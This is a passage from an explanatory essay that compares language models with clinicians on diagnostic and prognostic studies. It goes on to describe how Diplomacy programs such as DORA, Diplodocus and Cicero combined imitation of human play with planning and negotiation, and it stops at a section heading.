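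The two articles conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Brodeur and colleagues also found that the model did worst at triage, when it had the least information. Buckley and colleagues found the same pattern when they revealed 377 published cases piece by piece. OpenAI's o3 included the correct disease in its list 27 percent of the time after the first piece, and its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth. Early diagnosis is harder than final diagnosis for both models and physicians, and in the emergency records physicians trailed the model most at triage.

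### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use script concordance questions to test how examinees handle uncertainty as information arrives, the skill Rao and colleagues were interested in. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds one new fact. For example, a doctor is considering a blood clot in the lung for a woman with sudden chest pain, then learns that she has just taken a long flight. The examinee rates how the fact changes the likelihood of a clot, often on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

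There is no single correct answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it. The usual formula is

credit = panel members who chose this answer ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

If six of ten panel members choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. The panels are often small. *Contribution of an Early Internal Medicine Rotation to the Clinical Reasoning Learning*, a study of French residents, used 18 experts. In *Assessment of Emergency Medicine Residents’ Clinical Reasoning*, 13 attending physicians scored higher than residents in their first three years, which suggests that the test measures something gained through experience. But those attendings seem to have been the panel, and people tend to score well when their own answers helped set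 the scoring.

The largest study to give models the test used 750 questions from ten collections, covering several specialties and countries. The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the version that McCoy and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, which covered ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9 percent. Reasoning models matched or beat students on several collections but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

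o1-preview, which beat physicians on the journal's cases, scored only 58.2 percent here, less than the older GPT-4o. McCoy and colleagues found that models, especially those trained to reason at length, chose the ends of the scale too often. The models also changed their assessment when the new fact should have made no difference.

A low score on this test means that a model disagreed with the panel, which can happen for reasons other than poor judgment. Suppose the chance of a clot is 10 percent and the new fact is three times as common in people who have one. The chance rises to 25 percent. Two examinees who both have that probability in mind might still answer differently, one with "more likely" and the other with "much more likely". With the panel above, the second answer would lose five-sixths of the credit, so a different use of the scale is scored as if it were a clinical error. Different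 uses of the scale can't explain why a model reacts to an irrelevant fact, because the right answer is then zero however one reads the scale.

One of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments tested a similar skill against published evidence. In an earlier study, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the probability of a disease in five primary-care cases, then revised it after a positive or negative test result. An expert panel had worked out reference probabilities from the medical literature. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than those of o1-preview, and for one heart condition the model's revised estimates were far closer to the reference than theirs. Overall, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4. The experiment used only five cases, and the model may have been trained on the same literature that the panel used. Still, given this result, it is hard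 to conclude from the script concordance scores that models revise probabilities worse than clinicians do. The wide variation among clinicians is also the kind of noise that a model trained to imitate them should be able to remove.

This evidence does not show whether the newest models share the problem. The best model in the script concordance study dates from April 2025, and developers could plausibly reduce overconfidence on a five-point scale.

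### Altered exam questions

Ordinary medical exams no longer distinguish between good models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 answered between 95.6 and 97.2 percent of questions correctly on Japan's national licensing exam. A model could score this high by understanding the cases, or by recognising which answer usually goes with which symptoms.

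*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection of exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models tested did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

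The two versions of the test don't require quite the same clinical reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues argue that they do and that a model that truly reasons should therefore keep its score. Choosing "none of the other answers" is harder than choosing the best of four treatments, because the examinee has to be sure that every remaining treatment is wrong, not just see that one is better than the rest. In one of the original questions, the right answer was to reassure the patient. With that option gone, a model has to reject every alternative, and may instead choose the least bad one. Physicians might lose points in the same way, but none took the altered test.

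The drop shows that part of the models' original scores depended on seeing the correct answer on the page, but not how much they had memorised. The two models designed for reasoning lost least, as one would expect if they worked through more of the case. Brodeur and colleagues' tests of diagnosis are less open to this objection because the model had to list diagnoses itself, with no options to recognise.

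Newer models showed a similar unevenness on a prenatal diagnosis exam. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on questions that asked them to match related items. On questions that described a patient and required combining several findings, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician. This is one exam in a narrow specialty, and a chief physician is a high standard, but the gap is too large to ignore. It fits the uneven mixture better than it fits either general judgment or pure imitation.

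### What written cases leave out

In a written case, a doctor has already done much of the diagnostic work by questioning and examining the patient, deciding which details matter and writing them down in medical language.

Google has gone furthest in testing a system that does its own questioning. The first tests of its AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) used written cases and text chats with trained actors. NEJM Journal Watch describes a test on more than 300 NEJM conference cases in which AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians, even though the physicians had the test results and AMIE had only the history of the illness. In the chats, AMIE was as good as primary-care physicians at diagnosis, and in some respects better. Few physicians normally diagnose by text chat, so the format may have put them at a disadvantage.

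*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE on 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with the system up to five days before an appointment. A physician monitored the conversations for safety and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. AMIE had listed it in 90 percent of cases, and among its first three choices in 75 percent. Reviewers who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' own clinicians in their lists of diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

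The comparison was in some ways unfair to AMIE. The clinicians could examine the patient and had received AMIE's list beforehand, and their own notes went into the chart that later supplied the correct answer. But the patients were relatively easy to help by chat, because the clinic's staff had ruled out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints and people whose only device was a phone.

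Asking the right questions and ordering the right tests can be harder for models than reaching the diagnosis. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 333 cases. Each case has a patient played by a language model, a set of clinical tools, and hidden lists of questions to ask and steps to take. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7 percent of cases but completed everything on the lists in only 29.4 percent. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 87.4 and 24.3 percent. The models asked about nearly 90 percent of the required topics. They failed more often by skipping a required test or other action than by missing a question.

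Like Rao and colleagues' failure rates, the stricter score is hard to interpret without a human comparison, which the study does not have. A typical case has four required topics and five required actions, and a person who remembered each of the nine 90 percent of the time would complete all of them in only 39 percent of cases. But Fang and colleagues also compared diagnosis in conversation with diagnosis from a complete intake record, and this comparison does not depend on the strict scoring. It shows that skill at diagnosing from a record does not guarantee skill at getting the necessary information from a patient. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation than from the record, while DeepSeek-v4-pro did 34.5 points worse.

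Physical examination is harder still to include in a test. Brodeur and colleagues note that their experiments covered only text, while clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. The theory of imitation predicts that models will do worst where doctors can use such signs. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, a study of 120 patients at a lung clinic, reports results that fit this prediction. ChatGPT-5.2, given structured clinical data and chest X-rays, agreed with the reference diagnosis for 65.0 percent of patients, while the physicians' primary diagnosis agreed with it for 90.8 percent. The reference was another physician's diagnosis, so some of the physicians' lead may come from shared habits rather than accuracy.

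Case tests also need cases with answers. Editors choose the cases for the journal's conferences because they make good lessons, and rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones are overrepresented. Buckley and colleagues looked for harder cases in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for patients whose illness nobody has been able to identify. From the referral letter alone, CaBot (now using GPT-5.4) named the specific disease or gene for 64 percent of 72 patients. But for most of them, the "correct" answer was only the network's leading hypothesis, and some letters already mentioned it. In a set of 26 cases whose letters did not, CaBot succeeded in eight (31 percent), which is about half the overall rate but still impressive for such difficult cases.

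Choosing cases this way also changes how often each disease appears. Suppose a symptom is 20 times as common in people with a rare disease as in people without it. If the disease accounts for one in ten similar teaching cases, the symptom raises the probability of the disease from 10 percent to 69 percent. If only one in 10,000 clinic patients has the disease, the same symptom raises the probability to just 0.2 percent. A model or doctor that had learned from the teaching cases would order many unnecessary tests in the clinic, but the same habit would improve its score on teaching cases.

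## Studies of prognosis scored by what happened to patients

A prognosis is a forecast of how an illness will develop, such as whether a patient will die within a month or need a ventilator within two days. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis within days, but nobody can check a prognosis until the period it covers has passed. By then the doctor who made it may be treating other people, and the patient may have moved to another hospital or stopped answering calls. Some patients die of something else first, so nobody learns whether the predicted complication would have occurred.

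Treatment distorts the feedback further. Suppose a doctor correctly judges that each of 100 patients has a 30 percent chance of deteriorating. If the warning leads to closer monitoring that prevents half the cases, only 15 patients deteriorate, and the accurate forecast looks too pessimistic. Treatment decisions can also make a forecast look right. If a doctor expects a patient to die and the team therefore withdraws life support, the death appears to confirm the forecast.

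### How well clinicians predict

Clinicians' first impressions can be quite accurate. In *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty and comparing to gestalt*, Candel and Veldhuis (2025) studied 774 adults who arrived by ambulance at the emergency departments of a university hospital in Amsterdam in 2021. At handover, the paramedics, nurses and doctors present each rated how ill the patient seemed, from 0 (not ill) to 3 (severely ill). Candel and Veldhuis compared these ratings with two warning scores calculated mainly from vital signs. The main outcome was critical illness within three days, meaning death, admission to intensive care, sepsis or a heart attack. It occurred in 109 patients, and 55 died within 28 days.

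| | AUC, critical illness within 3 days | AUC, death within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Paramedics | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Nurses | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Doctors | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| International Early Warning Score | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ROX index (breathing rate and oxygen) | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The staff's large lead on critical illness is surprising, given how often formulas have beaten clinicians. This may be partly because hospital staff decide who goes to intensive care, and that decision was a major part of the outcome. Candel and Veldhuis suggest that staff may have been predicting the decision more than judging how ill the patient was. Paramedics and nurses predicted deaths hardly better than the scores did. Among the 551 patients treated in ordinary rooms, the nurses' lead on critical illness also shrank, to 0.74 against 0.70 for the Early Warning Score.

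The figures for doctors are less reliable than those for nurses. Doctors rated only 197 of the 774 patients, and a statistical procedure estimated the missing ratings, partly from the patients' outcomes. The staff gave no percentages, so the study shows how well they ranked patients but not whether they would have stated accurate probabilities.

### GPT-5.5 against two specialists

When a weak spot in an artery bursts and bleeds around the brain, a patient who survives may suffer a second injury, called delayed cerebral ischemia, because part of the brain gets too little blood. It typically develops between the third and fourteenth day and is especially hard to predict in sedated patients, whom doctors cannot examine properly.

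*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of this complication by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking and by two intensive care specialists, who had 14 and 16 years of experience in the field. The study used the records of 216 patients at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey. A panel that had not seen the forecasts judged that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not. It could not classify the other 15, which left 201 for the main analysis. The model and the specialists estimated each patient's risk from the first day's data, again after adding the third day's, and again after adding the fifth day's. The researchers ran the model in May 2026 on the ordinary ChatGPT website, with a new chat for every forecast.

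| AUC | Day 1 | Days 1 and 3 | Days 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.747 |
| First specialist | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.764 |
| Second specialist | 0.712 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| Average of the specialists' estimates | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, limited to four ranges | 0.666 | 0.688 | 0.724 |

Ay and colleagues ran a non-inferiority test, which is used to check whether one method is worse than another by more than a margin chosen beforehand, in this case an AUC of 0.10. The model passed if the whole 95 percent interval for its AUC minus the specialist's was above −0.10. On day 1, the model's AUC was 0.021 lower than the first specialist's, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.022, so it passed. It also passed the other five comparisons with individual specialists.

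The margin of 0.10 was generous. The first specialist's AUC on day 1 was 0.224 better than guessing, so a model could lose almost half of that advantage and still be within the margin. Ay and colleagues defend their choice by citing an earlier stroke study that used the same margin. The model would also have passed all six comparisons with a margin of 0.07, but only one with a margin of 0.05.

The answer format also favored the model, which could give any whole percentage, while the specialists chose one of four ranges (0–25, 26–50, 51–75 or 76–100 percent). If the model gave 45 percent to a patient who developed the complication and 30 percent to one who did not, the AUC would count the pair as correctly ranked. A specialist with the same estimates would put both patients in the 26–50 range, and the AUC counts a tie as only half correct.

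When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's answers into the same four ranges, its AUC on day 1 fell to 0.666. The interval for the difference between its AUC and the first specialist's was −0.109 to −0.012, so the model failed the non-inferiority test and ranked patients significantly worse than that specialist. It also narrowly failed against the second specialist, but still passed at the two later stages.

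Day 1 is the most important stage because 16 of the 60 patients already showed signs of the complication by day 5. The forecasters also saw repeated measurements of consciousness, and a drop in consciousness was one of the signs the panel used to identify the complication. Without those 16 patients, the model's AUCs at the three stages were 0.706, 0.700 and 0.710, so four more days of data did not measurably improve its forecasts.

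A simple score, the Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Early Brain Edema Score, did about as well as the model. It measures brain swelling on the first scan and had an AUC of 0.716 by itself, and the model was not significantly better at any stage. Ay and colleagues did not test the specialists against this score, but the specialists' AUCs on day 1 were almost the same as the score's.

### Caution and confidence

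Ay and colleagues also asked the model and the two specialists to rate each patient's risk as low, moderate or high. The most dangerous mistake is giving a low rating to a patient who goes on to develop the complication, and the model made it least often. Of the 60 patients who developed the complication, the model rated 7, 3 and 2 as low risk at the three stages, compared with 9, 7 and 9 for the first specialist and 14, 12 and 10 for the second.

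However, the model rated fewer patients as low risk. It gave that rating to 30.5 percent of the patients who never developed the complication, compared with about 53 percent for the specialists. On average, the model wrongly rated four to eight fewer patients as low risk at each stage than a specialist did, but it also rated about 32 more of the 141 unaffected patients as moderate or high risk. Those patients might have had unnecessary scans and monitoring. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a serious complication, but a specialist could make a similar one by being more cautious.

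The model's percentages were fairly well calibrated on day 1 and somewhat too high by the last stage, when a stated risk of 40 percent corresponded to an actual risk of about 32 percent. Its Brier scores, between 0.183 and 0.189, were modestly better than the 0.21 it would have scored by giving every patient the overall rate of 30 percent.

The model also gave each forecast a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the scores were a poor guide to accuracy, averaging about 74 for correct forecasts and 73 for wrong ones. Roughly a quarter of the forecasts with scores of 75 or more were wrong. A calibrated forecaster who is 75 percent sure would be wrong about as often, but predicting that no patient would develop the complication would have been wrong only 30 percent of the time.

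When the researchers had the model repeat its forecasts for 20 patients, its risk estimates differed by only about 4 percentage points on average. The model was still no better than the specialists, even though this kind of consistency is the source of the gain in judgmental bootstrapping.

The study provides little evidence about the sickest patients. It excluded 13 who died or were brain-dead before day 5, because they could not complete all three stages. The panel could not classify 15 cases because death or brain death had prevented a proper assessment. The day 1 results therefore apply only to patients who would survive until at least day 5, and doctors cannot know on day 1 which patients will.

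### Predicting death and intubation

Older models have also come close to specialists, though in smaller studies. Gorenshtein, Fistel and colleagues (2025), in *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department*, built a system around Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested it on 250 patients who had seen a neurologist in an Israeli emergency department in early 2024. Three senior neurologists reviewed 100 of these cases and estimated each patient's chance of dying within 230 days. The neurologists' average AUC was 0.91, and the system's was 0.90.

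Only 24 of the 250 patients died, so probably about ten of the 100 did. Each death would then account for a tenth of the AUC, and a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The system also looked up five similar past patients and what had happened to them in hospital, so it did not rely on imitation alone. But Gemini without this lookup had an AUC of 0.93 on all 250 patients, which suggests the lookup contributed little.

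The AUCs of about 0.9 do not show that these forecasters were better than the ones in Antalya. These forecasters assessed patients ranging from people with headaches to people with acute strokes, and Gorenshtein and colleagues suggest that the records made it easy to see who was likely to die. The patients in Antalya all had the same dangerous condition, which makes it harder to rank them by risk.

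Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT achieves comparable accuracy to specialist physicians*, followed 71 patients in China who were receiving high-flow oxygen through the nose. Doctors and models read a description of each patient after six hours of treatment and rated, on a six-point scale, how likely the patient was to need intubation (a breathing tube in the windpipe) within 48 hours. Fourteen patients needed it. GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.782 for specialists and 0.662 for non-specialists. Its lead over the specialists could easily be due to chance, but its lead over the non-specialists was statistically significant.

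The design may have made the doctors look worse. Three doctors in each group divided the patients among themselves, and the researchers pooled their ratings. If one doctor rated more strictly than another, the pooled ranking would be less accurate even if each had ranked their own patients perfectly. GPT-4 rated all 71 patients, so its ranking didn't have this problem. Intubation is also a doctor's decision, so the outcome reflects clinical judgment as well as the course of the illness.

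*Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (Stamm, Bader-El-Den and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed results for models of that period. GPT-4 predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for established clinical scores. But when GPT-4 Turbo predicted how long surgical patients would stay in intensive care, its average error was 1.1 days, no better than a baseline that ignored the patient's details.

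### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

GPT-3.5 took the same intubation test and ranked patients almost as well as the specialists (AUC 0.775), but it greatly overstated the risk. Liu and colleagues report that only 3 of the 32 patients it rated "possible" to need intubation needed it, as did 11 of the 27 it rated "likely". It placed only 12 of the 71 patients in the lower-risk half of the scale.

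An invented example shows how a model can rank patients well and still be badly wrong about their risk. Suppose two of ten patients will deteriorate. A model gives those two 90 and 80 percent, and gives each of the other eight 60 percent. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but its average forecast is 65 percent, while the true rate is 20 percent. Its Brier score is

(0.1² + 0.2² + 8 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.293

Forecasting a 20 percent risk for all ten patients would score 0.16, which is much better. A hospital that sent everyone with a risk above 50 percent to intensive care would send all ten if it used the model's forecasts.

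A hospital can correct this sort of error if it has records of what happened to earlier patients. If only 5 percent of patients given a 60 percent risk of deteriorating actually do so, staff can treat a prediction of 60 percent as 5 percent and still use the model's ranking of patients by risk. But this correction requires feedback, which is scarce in prognosis, and it may stop working when the developer updates the model or the hospital starts to see different kinds of patients.

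Correcting the probabilities doesn't help much when a model barely distinguishes between patients. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure. The 1,354 records were balanced between patients who died in hospital and patients who survived. GPT-4o predicted death for 93 percent of those who died, but also for 87 percent of those who survived. In the full group of 4,714 admissions, about 19 percent ended in death. At that rate, a prediction of death from GPT-4o would raise a patient's estimated probability of dying from 19 percent to only about 20 percent.

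The wording of the prompt probably explains some of this. GPT-4o had to answer "Yes" if the notes suggested that the patient was "at risk" of dying in hospital, and many intensive care patients are at risk but survive. Asking for a percentage would have been a fairer test. Alarming language in the notes may also have contributed. Survivors who GPT-4o wrongly predicted would die had notes about twice as long as those of survivors it judged correctly, and the longer notes often contained dense lists of serious conditions and emergency treatments. No clinicians made forecasts for the same patients, so the study does not show whether they would have done better.

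### Psychiatry and agreement with experts

In psychiatry, researchers more often score a model by whether it agrees with experts. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and found that only 13 compared models with clinicians using data from real patients. In two of the 41 studies, models predicted the long-term course of depression and schizophrenia from written case descriptions. GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard gave forecasts similar to the experts', while GPT-3.5 was more pessimistic. Without a record of how the patients fared, nobody can tell whether GPT-3.5's forecasts or the experts' were more accurate.

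*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) also used expert ratings as the standard for assessing suicide risk. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers with physicians' decisions to discharge patients, rather than with how the patients did afterwards.

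Gorenshtein and colleagues used both standards in one study. On the 100 shared cases, their system had an AUC of 0.91 for predicting which patients the hospital had admitted, compared with 0.87 for the neurologists. This shows only that the system was better at predicting other doctors' decisions. The three neurologists agreed only slightly about who should be admitted (0.21, where 1 is perfect), but their estimates of the risk of death agreed closely.

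*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a psychiatric study that did use later reports from patients, was less favourable to the model. The records came from Brightside, an American company that provides mental health care online. GPT-4 and six senior clinicians read what patients had written about their feelings on joining, then predicted whether each patient would report suicidal thoughts with a specific plan. The test of future risk included 120 patients who first reported a plan later, after about two months on average, and 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 predicted correctly for 61 percent of these patients, and the clinicians for 66 percent on average.

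The researchers then added whether the patient had attempted suicide before. The clinicians' accuracy rose to 71 percent, the same as a rule based only on past attempts would have achieved. GPT-4 identified more of the patients who later reported a plan, but its false alarms rose from 59 to 98 of the 200 patients who never reported suicidal thoughts. Only 14 of those 200 had attempted suicide, so at least 84 of the 98 false alarms were for patients whose text now included the statement that they had never done so. That exceeds the earlier total of 59. Adding this statement seems to have made GPT-4 more likely to flag a patient, perhaps because it mentioned suicide.

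GPT-4 also had trouble with the same patients as the clinicians. When all six clinicians were right, GPT-4 was right 89 percent of the time. All six were wrong about 38 patients, and Lee and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4 was right about only two of them. Imitating clinicians, including their blind spots, would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of information about the patients. Of the 38, 36 later reported a plan that no clinician had expected, and what they wrote on joining may have contained no sign of it.

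## Diplomacy and the planning that Cicero added to imitation

In games, a program can correct the blind spots it picks up from imitating people by playing millions of rounds and learning from the results. In the board game Diplomacy, however, a player also needs help from other people, and practice against copies of itself doesn't teach a program what people expect of an ally. The most successful Diplomacy programs have therefore combined imitation with planning.

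### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. If the players agree to a draw or time runs out, under a common scoring rule each player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would each average one-seventh of the total, or 14.3 percent.

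Before each move, players negotiate privately in pairs, but their promises aren't binding. Everyone then writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Players rarely get far without support from others, so they need allies, although only one of them can win outright. In a variant called no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from the moves.

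Diplomacy players get much better feedback than real diplomats. They see within minutes whether an ally kept a promise, and websites hold records of many thousands of games. Success at the game is therefore weak evidence of skill in negotiations whose results stay hidden for years.

### Why self-play failed among human allies

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns to repeat what works. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side starts with an advantage, a program trained this way for long enough approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not hold when success depends on cooperation, because there may be many workable ways to cooperate and people use only some of them.

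In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed that DORA, a program that learned without any human games, did well in a two-player version of Diplomacy but less well in the seven-player game against programs it had not trained with. In the two-player version, DORA took 87 percent of the score in 26 games against top players. In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA averaged only 11 percent against six copies of SearchBot, an older program based on human play, but a single SearchBot averaged just 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA. They also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. When either version played against six copies of the other, it averaged between 3 and 8 percent.

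DORA seems to have played well, but by conventions that only its own copies shared. Suppose two allies want to capture a province. One has to attack while the other supports, and the support order must match the attack exactly. It may not matter which of them attacks, but if they have learned opposite conventions about who does, both will attack or both will support, and the plan will fail. Language is the extreme case of this problem, because a program that learned to communicate only with its own copies would almost certainly not speak English.

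*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes DipNet, a program trained to imitate moves from more than 150,000 human games. It beat the popular rule-based programs of the time. Programs trained this way learn the conventions, but in Diplomacy they have tended to play worse than the people they copy. The small chess models, by contrast, played better than their sources because they filtered out random blunders.

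### Planning that stays close to human play

A method called piKL, from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combines the two approaches. It looks for the way of playing that maximises

objective = expected value − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the set of probabilities with which a player chooses each move, and τ is the set that a model trained on human games predicts. The expected value is how well the player can expect to do. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ:

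D(π, τ) = Σ π(move) × ln(π(move) ÷ τ(move))

It is zero when the two sets match. The number λ sets the price of departing from human habits. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best choice gives each move a probability proportional to

τ(move) × exp(value of the move ÷ λ)

Suppose a player can choose between a cautious move, which people make 90 percent of the time, and a bold move, which they make the other 10 percent. The cautious move leads on average to 20 percent of the final score, and the bold one to 30 percent.

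| How often the program plays the bold move | Expected value | Divergence | Objective at λ = 0.1 | Objective at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, as people do | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 23 percent | 0.223 | 0.071 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Always | 0.300 | 2.303 | 0.070 | 0.277 |

At the high λ of 0.1, the formula gives the bold move a probability of about 23 percent, which is more often than people play it but still recognisably human. At 0.01, the bold move's probability rises to more than 99.9 percent. In a real game the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, so piKL repeats the calculation for all the players, each time responding to the moves it has predicted so far.

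A program can use a high λ to predict other players' moves, assuming that they will mostly follow human habits but avoid obvious blunders, and a low λ to choose its own. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used this idea in self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. They then ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program.

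Two versions of Diplodocus, which differed in how closely training had tied them to human play, averaged 27 and 26 percent. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA, which was superhuman in the two-player game, ranked 32nd in these games with people and averaged 13 percent, slightly less than an equal share. The best human in the ranking averaged 25 percent, but the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the strongest players. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like as an ally.

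Diplodocus removed errors from human play, but it also used unusual strategies. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes some of them. As Germany, normally a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because they saw a naval Germany as no threat. In another game it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centers, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his for no tactical reason, which he took as an offer to work together. Once he had left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack. Zijlstra has since adopted some of its ideas, but still finds its German opening too risky. These are one player's recollections, but they suggest that the program did more than reproduce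 what people already did.

### How Cicero connects plans and messages

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced Cicero, a program that plays the full game, including negotiation in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes its parts. The messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by 2026 standards. After general training on internet text, the model learned to predict the almost 13 million messages in 40,408 online games. For each message, its input included the earlier conversations, the board, recent moves and the sender's rating.

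Such a model would only write what a typical player might write. To make its messages follow a plan, the researchers labelled every training message with an intent, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation ended there. They couldn't use the moves the players went on to make, because some senders were lying and others changed their minds. They trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players appeared to be truthful. They gave this model each conversation up to the message in question, added an artificial agreement at the end, and used its prediction as the label. The labels matched the content of the messages 97 percent of the time on a small test set, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method. The language model learned from these labels what people write when they have particular moves in mind. If the intent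 is for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, it might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

Cicero starts planning by predicting every player's move. A model trained on human games makes a first estimate from the board and Cicero's conversation with each player. A version of piKL then shifts the estimate towards moves that would benefit the player. A promise raises the predicted probability of the promised move, but piKL lowers it again if breaking the promise would benefit the player, without Cicero ever explicitly deciding whether the player is lying. Because conversations are private, Cicero also has to predict an enemy's move without assuming that the enemy knows about Cicero's agreements with others.

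In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to stop fighting England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it withdraws its own. If England responds with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of two provinces, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

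Cicero then chooses its own move by maximising

value of the move + λ × ln(τ(move))

with λ at 0.003. If value means the expected share of the score, a move that people would make only once in 1,000 such positions loses 0.003 × 6.9, or about 0.02. Cicero will therefore choose a very unusual move if it is worth about two percentage points more than the obvious one. The estimates of value come from self-play, with piKL keeping the simulated players close to human habits.

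The chosen move becomes Cicero's half of the intent. For the recipient's half, Cicero picks the plausible move by the recipient that would help Cicero most. It recalculates everything whenever it sends or receives a message, so a plan can change several times in one turn.

Several filters then check each message that the language model proposes. One set of 16 classifiers caught 83 percent of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter caught 65 percent of messages that contradicted the intended moves. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocks messages that would hurt Cicero, such as one telling a victim about a coming attack. In 62 percent of cases, experts preferred the messages that passed this filter to the ones it blocked.

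### Message ratings and league results

To measure what the intents contributed, experts rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game situations.

| Percent of messages | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9 | 76.2 | 20.6 |
| With the board | 84.1 | 83.3 | 29.4 |
| With the board and intents | 87.3 | 92.9 | 37.3 |

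Messages fit the board better mostly because the model was given the state of the board. Adding intents mainly made messages fit the plan better. That gain, 12 messages out of 126, is probably real, but the gain of ten high-quality messages could more easily be chance. Experts judged single messages, so their ratings don't show whether the intents helped Cicero win.

Cicero then played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The other players did not know they were playing against a program, and only one later mentioned suspecting that one of Cicero's accounts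 might be a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short turns helped hide its mistakes, since people in a hurry make similar ones.

The league result shows that Cicero could beat experienced people at a game that requires their cooperation, but not how much of its success came from persuasion and how much from tactics.

### How much the talking contributed

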